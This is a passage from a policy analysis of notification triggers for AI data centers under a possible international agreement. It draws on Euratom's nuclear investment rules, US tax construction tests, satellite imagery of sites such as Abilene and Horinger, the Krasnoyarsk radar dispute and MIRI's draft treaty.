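The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 1209/2000* (2000) requires companies to disclose a project's location, general plans, methods of financing and cost, and to name the operator and the main equipment supplier. They must also give a timetable for the main orders, the first supplier contracts, the start of construction and the opening. For some types of plant they must list annual supplies, including power requirements. An AI developer could probably provide most of the equivalent details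 before its first big order, though it might not want its supplier to know it had already been chosen. The Commission can publish a project only if the company and the member state agree.

Under amendments made in 2003, the Commission has two months after receiving a complete notice either to issue a recommendation stating that the project raises no doubts or to open a detailed examination. If it does neither, the project counts as compliant with the treaty.

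In a detailed examination, the company normally gets up to two months to comment, and the Commission tries to finish within six months. If the Commission takes longer, the company can demand a recommendation within two more months. A disputed project could therefore take 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 months, or longer if the Commission first had to request missing information. The three-month wait would have ended long before then. The regulation only recommends that companies wait until the process ends, and the Commission's final recommendation is not legally binding either.

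The Commission still has some influence afterwards. It monitors how companies respond to its recommendations and can revoke any that relied on incorrect information. Companies must also notify it again of any change they make while carrying out the project.

### Poland's first nuclear plant

The rule's main weakness for data centers is the difficulty of identifying the first supplier contract, as a current project in Poland illustrates. The state-owned company Polskie Elektrownie Jądrowe (PEJ) plans three Westinghouse reactors on the Baltic coast. It notified the Commission in July 2025 (Creamer Media, 2025). World Nuclear News' *PEJ seeks European Commission approval for nuclear project* explains that PEJ needs the Commission's opinion to get a construction license from Poland's nuclear regulator. The opinion therefore matters a great deal in practice, even though it isn't binding under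 the treaty. PEJ applied for the license in March 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission had given its opinion by early December.

When PEJ gave notice, it had been working with Westinghouse and the American construction company Bechtel for almost two years. The table compares its notice with agreements that might count as the first supplier contract. The dates come from the Polish government, Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) and World Nuclear News' *Poland begins ordering long-lead components for first AP1000* (2026).

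| Agreement or order | Date | When PEJ's notice came |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to design the plant | September 2023 | 22 months after |
| Interim agreement to continue the design work | April 2025 | Under 3 months after |
| Contract for turbines and generators | Reported in January 2026 | About 6 months before |
| PEJ tells Westinghouse to start ordering six reactor components | October 2026 | 15 months before |
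| Main construction contract | Planned for the end of 2026 | About 17 months before |

PEJ gave notice about two years late if the design contract counts, but about three months early if only equipment does. The equipment-only reading seems more natural, since the form concerns equipment suppliers, and there is no sign that anyone has accused PEJ of being late.

The equipment orders are also hard to classify. The turbine maker, Arabelle Solutions, expects to start fabrication only after PEJ signs the main construction contract, according to World Nuclear News' *Arabelle turbines selected for Polish plant*. The October order covers technical documents, supplier selection and the first purchases of materials, but PEJ will order the finished components separately. Westinghouse then placed "conditional purchase orders" with four Polish companies, and in November it ordered engineering and procurement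 work on the steel containment vessel from the Japanese firm IHI, according to World Nuclear News' *Partners prepare to procure next batch of equipment for Polish plant* (2026).

PEJ had good reasons to proceed in stages. Its president, Marek Woszczyk, told the Polish newspaper Parkiet (*Polski atom coraz bliżej. Ruszają zamówienia na pierwszy reaktor*, 2026) that the approach would secure factory capacity while keeping spending and risk under control. Very few companies can make the containment vessel. Wojciech Wrochna, a government official, said ordering early also gave PEJ time to negotiate the main contract without delaying the plant. AI developers face similar pressures, so they are also likely to reserve equipment before they fully commit to a project.

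Physical work also began before the main contract was signed. Earthworks started in August 2026, but PEJ doesn't plan to apply for its building permit until 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *PEJ applies for early works permit for nuclear power plant* (2026).

The uncertainty matters little for a reactor due to open in 2036, about 11 years after the notice. But the design and turbine contracts were about 28 months apart, longer than the largest AI data centers take to go from empty land to first operation.

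### Orders that don't belong to one project

A large AI company might sign a framework contract with a chip maker for several years of supply and decide later where each shipment will go. If signing that contract triggered the duty to notify, the company would have to describe a site it had not yet chosen. Otherwise, the trigger would have to be the decision to assign chips to a site, which might come very late.

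In an example with invented numbers, a company assigns 150,000 chips to a building two months before delivery, then takes three months after delivery to install and test them. If the company has a month to file after assigning the chips and other states need six months to respond, the useful warning is 5 − 1 − 6 = −2 months. Under a Euratom-style rule, the company would have to give notice three months before assigning the chips, so the useful warning would be 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 months. The three-month wait makes the rule workable in this case, but it would stop a company from quickly sending chips to a different site when a building ran late. Companies would probably object to that more than to the paperwork.

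Transformers usually have to match the voltage and layout of a particular substation, so an order for one is more likely to identify a site. Even so, a buyer can reserve a slot in a factory's production schedule and settle the details later.

The treaty would also need a rule for cancellable orders. If only unconditional orders counted, a developer could avoid notification by adding a condition to every contract, such as the approval of a permit. If every provisional order counted, the treaty body would receive notices for equipment that nobody ended up buying. A reasonable compromise would be to count an order once the buyer has made a payment it can't recover or the factory has started work. Both events leave records, although other states would need access to them.

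A developer might also order turbines for one campus and install them at another, which would then have no supplier contract of its own. Euratom's duty to report changes would cover the first campus if the developer had already given notice of it. Drafters could cover the second by treating a transfer of equipment as a new order, even between two branches of the same company.

Stockpiles are harder to cover. Treaty negotiations could take years, during which a company or government could fill warehouses with chips and transformers and have no orders left to report. The own-resources deadline might still apply if the owner did the installation itself, but in a finished building the only work left might be bolting racks to the floor. The treaty would therefore have to define "work" to include installing AI chips, the last milestone before operation. It would also have to require every state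 to declare its existing chips when the agreement took effect.

Facilities already under construction are easier to include. Romania's Cernavoda 3 and 4 reactors were partly built when the European Commission gave a positive opinion on their construction, according to World Nuclear News' *EC approves completion of Romanian reactors*. An AI agreement could similarly require notice before the next phase of construction on an unfinished campus.

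A state with its own chip makers may not need a contract. A ministry could tell a state-owned factory where to send its output, and no foreign supplier would have a copy of the order. This is a real possibility in China, which has domestic AI chip makers such as Huawei. But a private American company that designs its own chips, as Google does, still pays another company to manufacture them. For a state that makes everything itself, the own-resources deadline is the useful one, since foreign satellites can help date the start of construction.

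### Checking notices against suppliers' records

Supplier records may be more useful for checking notices than for triggering them. A chip maker knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, and a transformer maker knows each unit's capacity and delivery address and often sends engineers to help install it. If suppliers had to report large deliveries, a treaty body could compare their lists with the notified sites. Texas is trying something similar by asking developers for purchase orders or delivery schedules as part of its grid audit.

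The Euratom form would make it fairly easy to compare a developer's declaration with its supplier's records, because the form includes the main supplier and the dates of the main orders. A developer that wanted to hide an order or change its date would then need the supplier to falsify its records too.

For chips, the treaty body could also check the national total:

unexplained chips = *S* − *N* − *E* − *K*

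To find how many chips in a country are unexplained, a regulator can take the number suppliers have delivered there and subtract those at notified sites, those at sites too small to need notice, and those in storage, scrapped or sent abroad. Suppose suppliers report delivering one million chips, of which 820,000 are at notified sites, 120,000 are at small sites, and 40,000 are in storage, scrapped or abroad. The remaining 20,000 are unexplained.

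A two percent error in the suppliers' total could explain the whole gap. The check would still be good evidence against a secret site with 100,000 chips if the other figures were sound, but it could not rule out four hidden clusters of 5,000 chips each.

Those other figures may be the weak point. Server makers, cloud companies and resellers often stand between the chip maker and the final user, and some chips cross borders illegally. Suppliers in countries outside the agreement would have no duty to report. Small sites are also a problem, because the treaty body would have to count chips in buildings that are exempt from notification.

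Inspectors can't get a similar total from transformer records, since utilities and factories buy large transformers too. But a transformer is heavy and stays in one place, so inspectors can use the record to find an address. Chip deliveries to the same address would then suggest what the building is for.

### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips mainly because a dangerous amount of computing may not need a conspicuous building. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. When they wrote in 2024, an estimated 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a state could place such a cluster in an existing facility.

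Twenty of these clusters, each at a different site, would have 100,000 chips in total and draw about 120 megawatts. Training one model across all of them would be less efficient than using a single site, but Scher and Thiergart think that a state determined to cheat could easily afford, say, a 30 percent increase in cost. They also estimate that each year's chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's. At that rate, the power one cluster needs for the same computing would fall from 6 megawatts to about 1.5 in three years.

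They also object that a search for buildings would cover too much. In 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to non-AI work. That share has probably fallen since, but inspectors would still visit many buildings with no AI chips, and some of those would house classified government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories can make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record new chips as they left these factories, locate existing ones through declarations and visits, and then use cameras or security features in the chips to confirm that they had not been moved.

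This is a strong argument for tracking chips to catch small, scattered clusters, but a weaker one for using them to get advance notice, because chips are among the last things to reach a new site. At Abilene, the first racks arrived about 12 months after land clearing began, and a system that tracked only chips might not have identified the campus before then. Chip tracking would also miss chips made in a secret factory and older chips that their owners had not declared.

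Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data center construction. Baker and colleagues likewise think verification must rule out both hidden data centers and large collections of chips spread over many places. The two methods would also support each other. If a tracked shipment arrived at a large building that nobody had reported, other states would have evidence of a missed deadline before the chips started running, though perhaps by only a few weeks.

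## Breaking ground

At Abilene, satellite images showed cleared land about a year before the first chip racks arrived. Groundbreaking is usually the first milestone that other states can date without records from the developer, its suppliers or its government. But construction begins in stages, so a rule has to specify which work counts as groundbreaking.

### When construction starts

"Breaking ground" is a subjective term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. It usually means the first excavation and preparation of the soil, but other work comes before and after. Surveyors map the site and drilling crews test the soil. Other crews remove trees and old structures, then level the land. Excavators dig for the foundations only after that. Factories elsewhere may already be making parts for the building.

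On a fast project these dates are close together. SynMax, which sells construction forecasts based on weekly satellite monitoring, followed a Meta site where the first structures went up eight weeks after land clearing (*Data Center Construction Trends*, 2026). At Abilene, by contrast, a rule that counted Lancium's 2022 substation would have given at least 33 months' warning, while a rule that counted only work on the AI buildings would have given 16.

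### The American tax tests

American tax law shows how companies respond when a lot of money depends on the day construction starts. Under a law passed in July 2025, wind and solar projects that began construction by July 4, 2026, could keep their tax credits even if they entered service after 2027. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long accepted two ways to prove that construction had begun. The physical work test requires "physical work of a significant nature", and the five percent safe harbor requires the developer to have incurred at least five percent of the project's total cost.

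In August 2025 the IRS's *Notice 2025-42* (2025) removed the spending test for all wind projects and all but the smallest solar ones. A federal court threw out the notice on June 6, 2026, four weeks before the deadline, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *District Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42, Restoring Five Percent Safe Harbor Option* (2026). Both tests were therefore valid when the deadline passed. However, in *Wind and Solar Safe Harbor Survives Court Ruling* (2026), Hall and Krouglov expected the government to appeal.

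The physical work test predates the notice and still applies after the ruling. The table shows how the test applied to wind farms under the notice, and whether outsiders could see the same work from above.

| Work | Does it start construction for tax purposes? | Does it show in satellite images? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and test drilling | No | Rarely |
| Clearing the site | No | Yes, even in free images |
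| Reshaping the land | No | Yes |
| Digging for a foundation | Yes | Usually |
| Making custom parts in a factory under a binding contract | Yes | No |
| Making parts the supplier normally keeps in stock | No | No |

The test depends on the kind of work, not the amount. The notice also treats turbines as a single project if they share enough features, such as an owner, a substation or a loan. Digging one foundation could therefore count as starting construction of an entire wind farm, and so could a factory's work on a custom transformer before any work had begun at the site.

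Developers planned around these rules. The accounting firm Plante Moran (2026) reports that they raced to start physical work and documented it closely. Norman (2026), in *US solar developers are getting creative—and risky—ahead of the safe harbour deadline*, reports that products tailored to a particular project made a stronger case for qualifying. The rush left investors and buyers questioning whether some of the work qualified, according to Law360's *Clean-Energy Projects Face Scrutiny After Tax Credit Rush*.

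A treaty should not copy the IRS definition. The IRS excludes cheap work such as clearing because solar developers want an early start date, but an AI developer that would rather give notice late wants a late one. Under that definition, the AI developer could clear and level hundreds of acres before it had to notify anyone.

The air permit rules are a closer parallel, since a narrow reading of "begin actual construction" benefits developers who must wait for a permit. The EPA (2026) acknowledges that it has been unclear since the program began which work developers can do before they get the permit.

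A notification rule should therefore count clearing and leveling as well as digging. It should exclude surveys and test drilling, which a developer may carry out on several sites before choosing one. Factory work fits better under a rule on equipment orders, because foreign satellites can't detect it. But the IRS's approach to grouping turbines is worth borrowing. Buildings on adjoining land could count as one data center if they share a substation, permits or a construction contract, which would make it harder to split a campus into small projects.

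### How satellites date the work

An analyst usually starts with an approximate location. Epoch AI gets these from news reports, company statements and permits. It also sometimes finds sites by chance, as when its researchers were looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, and found Amazon and Microsoft sites as well.

The next step is to look through free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel covers ten meters of ground, which is too coarse to show a generator but good enough to show a field turning into bare soil. A new image is available roughly every three days, which keeps the range of possible start dates short. If clouds hid the site two times out of three, clear images would be nine days apart on average, with longer gaps during cloudy spells. The images would still date the start of work accurately enough for a rule that allows a month for filing.

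The Federation of American Scientists tested this approach on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 3, 2024, shows storage units and two fenced construction yards. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14 shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. The developer, Khazna, announced the next day that it had broken ground. The two images alone would place the start within about five months, and only if the construction yards do not count as the start.

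Khazna's later announcements were less reliable. It said on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that it had not finished laying the foundations. The steel appears to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", which is another reason a treaty should define its terms.

Once the buildings are up, analysts need sharper commercial images, with pixels of 50 centimeters or less. They look for three things in combination:

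- cooling units, which are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building;
- backup generators, which stand in rows along the walls;
- a substation, which in the United States is usually a gray slab covered with electrical equipment.

A similar building with trucks and loading bays around its edges is more likely to be a warehouse.

Buying sharp satellite images of all of China just once would cost more than $140 million, even at about $15 per square kilometer, the lowest commercial price that the Federation of American Scientists gives. It makes more sense to search the free images for large clearings and buy sharp images only of the suspicious ones. Governments with their own satellites can take sharp images more freely, but they also have other targets to watch.

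### Estimating size from cooling equipment

With images sharp enough to count the fans, usually with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, Epoch AI can estimate how much power the computers use:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. The estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values, but Epoch AI tuned the model using those values, so this range may overstate the model's accuracy. Epoch AI also found that about 80 percent of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a better guide.

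Suppose a treaty covered sites with at least 500 megawatts of IT power. An estimate of 400 megawatts would mean the true figure was probably between 286 and 560, so the site might or might not be covered. The estimate would have to reach about 700 megawatts before other states could be fairly confident the site was covered.

Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Combining several kinds of evidence helps. Estimates from six sources put facility power at Abilene between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

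### What satellites miss

Some data centers lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Substations in China are often indoors. A converted factory may show no land clearing, and a small data center can fit into an ordinary commercial building.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate, dated December 3, 2026, compares the computing at the sites in the database with a total based on chip sales. The remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden, because the database leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, with some exceptions, and many sites below 100 megawatts. Those smaller sites could add up to a significant amount of computing.

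Even at the top of that range, a specialist group using mostly public sources could not account for about a fifth of the world's capacity. To get its figure of 98.5 percent, the AI Futures Project assumes that governments would do much better.

Finding a site is also harder than dating one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find large data centers without already knowing where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi knowing only the county, but it could recognize the company's usual design. A secret government project might not match any design Epoch AI knows. But once someone finds a site, analysts can check old images to see when work began, so a late discovery can still prove a missed deadline.

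### Visible before its purpose is known

Cleared land looks much the same whether the owner plans a data center or a warehouse. Foundations show the size of the building, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests they may also show where the rows of racks will go. But the cooling equipment, which is the most useful evidence, usually arrives after the roof is built.

At Abilene, the first shell was complete nine months before Building 1 was fully operational. If other states had waited for cooling equipment before responding, and had needed six months to respond, they would have had at most about three months to spare. Under Epoch AI's default assumption of 150 days from roof to first operation, they would have been about a month short. Notification at groundbreaking would solve this problem, because the builder would have to state the building's purpose at a stage when satellites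 could check only the date.

A builder can lie about a project's purpose, as the Soviet Union did about a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border and faced across eastern Siberia.

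American photo interpreters identified the Soviet radar at Abalakovo in July 1983, when it was already in the middle stage of construction. They estimated when work had begun by comparing the site with similar Soviet radars, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report since declassified. From the transmitter building, they estimated two to two and a half years of work. The receiver building had reached a stage that took 12 to 21 months at other sites, and the interpreters attributed the difference to slower construction. From the receiver alone, they could have estimated a start date as much as 18 months later.

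The interpreters also had to judge the radar's purpose from its shape. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while the radars that managed Moscow's missile defenses leaned back at 25. The interpreters concluded it was for early warning. But in 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* said it could direct interceptor missiles, a more alarming use.

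The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a classified American report said the radar could not track space launches and filled the last gap in Soviet warning coverage. The Federation of American Scientists was not convinced, and wrote in March 1984 that the dispute came down to "the interpretation of intent".

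Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note dated December 24, 1986, and later published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Construction stopped in October 1987. But in July 1988 a senior Soviet arms control official said publicly that the radar was for tracking space objects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation only in October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

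The radar's location and direction were plain to see, but the dispute lasted more than six years because the treaty's restriction depended on what the radar was for. Under a rule requiring notice of any large radar before digging began, the Soviet Union would have had to declare the site or break the rule, whatever the radar's purpose. The same reasoning favors defining covered data centers by features visible from outside.

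American officials also had to decide how serious the violation was. A National Security Council paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* considers whether the radar was a material breach. Under international law, violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose is a material breach. Drafters of an AI agreement could settle this in advance by stating that the duty to notify is essential to the agreement's purpose.

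The Americans also missed about two years of construction, which is longer than the largest AI sites take to go from empty land to operation. Satellites now pass over far more often, but someone still has to examine the right images.

### Delays and cancellations

Many projects fall behind schedule after groundbreaking. Khazna first said Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026. Such a delay gives other states more time, but a cancellation makes the notification a false alarm.

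There appear to be no published figures on how often developers abandon AI data centers after breaking ground. SynMax's figures come closest, but they don't separate delayed projects from cancelled ones. Developers had announced 2026 openings for nearly 600 American projects, with more than 30 gigawatts of capacity. By April, SynMax considered only about 200 of them, with about 10 gigawatts, likely to open that year. A rule triggered by these announcements would have produced no false alarms if the other 400 were all merely late, and two for each real facility if developers had cancelled them all. The false-alarm rate after groundbreaking should be lower, since many of the announced projects may never have reached that point.

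Projects that do break ground are being built faster. SynMax examined 138 due to open in 2025 and found that the median build time was about five months shorter than in older forecasting models. If Abilene had been built five months faster, a notification at land clearing would have given four months of useful warning instead of nine.

The 2025 pause at the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site shows why a treaty body shouldn't close its file on a paused project too soon. Epoch AI interpreted the pause as a delay, not a cancellation, and a year later Microsoft announced an expansion of the same complex. But an idle site can look the same in a satellite image whether or not its owner plans to return.

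A half-finished building can also open quickly once work resumes. If a developer finished the shell, paused for a year and then restarted, the remaining work might take nine months, as it did at Abilene, or only five, which is Epoch AI's default. With one month for filing and six for a response, useful warning from the restart would be two months in the first case and minus two months in the second. A notification should therefore stay in force during a pause, and the developer should have to report before work resumes.

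The IRS has a rule for slow projects that a treaty could adapt. A wind or solar farm keeps its original start date if it opens within four calendar years after the year construction began. If it opens later, its owner must show that work was continuous, apart from delays outside the owner's control, such as a late grid connection. A treaty body could review any site still unfinished after four years, and close the file only if the developer had given up the project and inspectors agreed.

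### Rules based on percentage completed

China has reportedly used construction progress to decide how a rule applies. Regulators ordered state-funded data centers less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. investingLive (2025) adds that the regulators would review more advanced projects individually. The distinction makes sense for a ban, because changing chips is cheaper before the owner has designed and fitted out the building around them.

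A percentage would be hard to apply as a trigger for notification. The reports do not explain what the 30 percent measures. If it means total cost, a data center could be almost finished and still fall below it. Epoch AI's cost model assigns only $12 billion of every $38 billion to land and construction, so a developer could spend 95 percent of that $12 billion before reaching 30 percent of the total.

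If the percentage measures finished buildings, chips could already be running at a partly completed site. At Abilene, two of the eight buildings were operating by the end of 2025, so the campus was 25 percent complete by that count. This may be why the Chinese order refers to chips already installed at sites below the threshold.

The owner would also control most of the figures. A company that wanted to keep its foreign chips under the Chinese order had a reason to overstate its progress, but an owner subject to a notification rule would have a reason to understate it, or to lower the percentage by adding a later phase to the plan. A visible stage, such as the first completed roof, would be easier to check. But at Abilene, waiting for the first roof would have left only two months of useful warning, compared with nine from land clearing.

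## Switching on the power

The last steps in a project, from connecting the power to running the chips, produce the best evidence of a site's size and purpose but leave other states the least time to use it.

### From grid connection to full capacity

According to Epoch AI, some companies call a data center "operational" from the day the site draws operating power, and others from the day the first computing clusters come online. A treaty would have to distinguish at least five events.

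| Milestone | What happens | What could date it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The utility finishes the link and can deliver power to the site | Utility records |
| First power to a building | The permanent supply reaches the building's equipment | Meter readings |
| Chip installation | Technicians put AI chips in place and connect them | Delivery records, serial numbers |
| First computing work | The chips start training a model or serving customers | Operator's logs, heat, power draw |
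| Full capacity | All the planned racks are working | Operator's records, with cooling equipment as a rough check |

Grid connection can come early in a project or not at all. Lancium's first substation at Abilene went up before the campus had any AI buildings, and sites with their own gas plants may never connect.

The first computing work is hard to define because technicians run test programs on new chips, and a large test can look much like a training run. A company could train a model for weeks and call it testing. A data center may never reach full capacity, since operators often leave some racks empty.

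### One campus, several start dates

A campus that opens in phases passes most of these milestones once for each building. One example is Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where crews began clearing land for all three zones on October 8, 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The table shows when each building with enough cooling for AI started, or should start, and the running total for the campus.

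| Building | In operation | Total H100-equivalents | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By June 11, 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| 4 | By May 12, 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| 5 | By August 18, 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| 2 | About December 22, 2026 (estimate) | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| 6 | About February 17, 2028 (estimate) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The first and last dates are 32 months apart, and Huawei had not started Building 3 by August 2026. One report suggests the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings, though nobody has confirmed that plan.

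Suppose a treaty covered sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents and required notice at first operation. If only working chips counted, the Horinger site would become notifiable with Building 2, about 18 months after Building 1 began running. If planned capacity counted, Huawei would have had to give notice when Building 1 began running, when the site had less than a fifth of that capacity.

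A site can also cross a threshold quickly. Another campus that Epoch AI tracks grew from an estimated 21,000 to 123,000 H100-equivalents between August and December 2025. A treaty body that checked it once a year could have missed the whole change.

### The case for waiting

Few owners fill a building with AI chips and leave them idle, so a notification at chip installation would almost never concern an abandoned project. If 98 of every 100 sites that installed chips went on to operate as covered facilities, one notification in 50 would be a false alarm.

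The building's purpose is also much clearer by then. At Horinger, all three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) concludes that the North zone's buildings are unlikely to house powerful AI chips, because they have far fewer cooling towers. Inspectors can count the chips once they are in place.

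Postponing a late milestone is also expensive. In Epoch AI's cost model, computing hardware costs $26 billion per gigawatt. If that hardware lost its value evenly over five years, each idle month would cost about $430 million per gigawatt, so few developers would delay the start just to put off a notification.

Working chips also give off heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes thermal satellite images with 3.5-meter pixels that show whether all or only part of a site is running. The company says the change is often visible days or weeks before the owner announces it. But SatVu sells these images to investors, and its article does not report how often conclusions drawn from them are correct. Its example is a Bitcoin mine in Texas, which heat alone can't distinguish from an AI data center. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a foreign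 government would rarely be free to fly a drone over a rival's data center.

Power draw is easier to measure if the utility cooperates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states could share it more easily. The draft's appendix suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter, because smelters draw about as much power as AI data centers and an owner could secretly convert one into a data center. A site that generates its own power would not appear in a utility's data, though its turbines would be visible from above.

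### What 150 days leaves an inspector

Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both before it counts the building as operational.

Individual buildings can differ a lot from this default. Epoch AI estimated that Google's first building in Omaha was operational six months after its roof was complete. For Building 2 at Horinger, it allowed three months after the structure was complete. In February 2025, Building 4 there was complete except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not consider it operational until May 2026.

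If the chips start running 150 days after the roof is finished and the owner has a month to file, an inspector has about four months before they run. The hall would be empty for only part of that time, which limits when monitoring equipment can be installed in it. At Abilene, racks began arriving three months before Building 1 was in full operation. With the same delivery period on a 150-day schedule, the inspector would have about one month to agree on the positions of cameras and power meters before the racks arrived. That might be enough if the equipment were already in storage, but not if it still had to be made.

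Later triggers leave even less time. If filing takes one month and a response takes six, notice at the first rack delivery at Abilene, three months before Building 1 was in full operation, would have given 3 − 1 − 6 = −4 months of useful warning. Notice on the day of full operation would have given −7 months.

If the rules barred the owner from starting the chips until inspectors were ready, a six-month delay would cost about $2.6 billion per gigawatt on the same assumptions, and owners would press inspectors to hurry. With earlier notice, inspectors could do much of the same work during construction.

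A rule could also require notice a fixed number of days before the planned start, as the original nuclear rule does with its 180 days. Other states would then depend on the owner's forecast, which they could check against heat or moving fans only once the chips were running. Under any of these versions, objections would come late, because the owner would already have paid for the building and probably ordered the chips.

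### MIRI's 16-chip line

MIRI's draft centers on declarations of existing chips. It aims to halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability by banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>.

To enforce these limits, the draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, if the chips are in one place, share fast connections or work together over a network. States would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and states would update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay in place if inspectors could monitor them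 properly.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a cluster of that size is typical of a well-funded university lab. A limit of 16 H100s is still very low for AI data centers. A single Nvidia rack with 72 B200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, has the capacity of about 180 H100s, or 11 times the limit.

MIRI chose the line partly to match the training limits. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach the threshold for monitoring and two years to reach the threshold for prohibition. A secret cluster below the line could therefore do some training that should be monitored, but prohibited training would be impractical. Few private individuals own that many chips, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists.

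The threshold also reflects which clusters authorities might be able to find, although MIRI expects that even a cluster of 16 would be difficult to find. The table combines MIRI's estimates of training time, ease of detection and registration time for each cluster size.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> operations | MIRI's view of detection | Expected registration |
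|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably relatively easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | May become quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

As the last row shows, the draft's main text requires a full register within 120 days, but its appendix gives authorities up to two years to find the smallest covered clusters. MIRI also considers registering the largest clusters first and giving smaller ones later deadlines. Such a schedule could give states more opportunities to hide chips, according to commentary on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

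The training times are a serious problem for a late trigger. If a state had a month to report a new site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the site could do enough computation to reach the banned limit more than 200 times over before the notification was due. The delay matters less under an agreement only to share information, but notice after startup would be nearly useless for a ban on large training runs.

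### What the draft requires for new sites

No article requires notice of a planned or unfinished data center. The declaration rules would apply to a new building only when it was due to receive a covered cluster, since all such clusters must be in declared facilities. The draft's definition of AI hardware includes power supplies and cooling equipment, but a building with both but no chips would not have to appear on the register.

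Several other duties would give some warning. States would have to tell the agreement's technical body about any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, and the transfer could not proceed without approval. The body would coordinate tracking of new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared cluster. For loose chips, states would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters.

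At Abilene, 14 days' notice before the first rack delivery would have come about three and a half months before Building 1 was in full operation. Because the rule also requires approval, the technical body could make up for the short notice by delaying a delivery until inspectors were ready, but the building would already be nearly finished. MIRI says a site's chips must go elsewhere if authorities can't adequately secure or monitor it, and an owner would much rather learn that before construction.

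As a step toward a full agreement, the draft includes a stage in which the United States and China would exchange confidential information every year, including data center locations and capacities. The draft doesn't specify whether this would cover sites under construction. MIRI may have seen less need for a construction rule because its agreement would ban the largest training runs and could limit chip production, which would give companies fewer reasons to build giant new sites.

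### What outsiders could learn about Horinger

Epoch AI's November 2026 study shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site without its owner's help. But that site, Horinger, was not secret. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported its groundbreaking ceremony three days later and gave its planned area as 398 hectares. Cottier and Bye also had company documents and a local government notice that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing, whereas for a secret site they might have had only the images.

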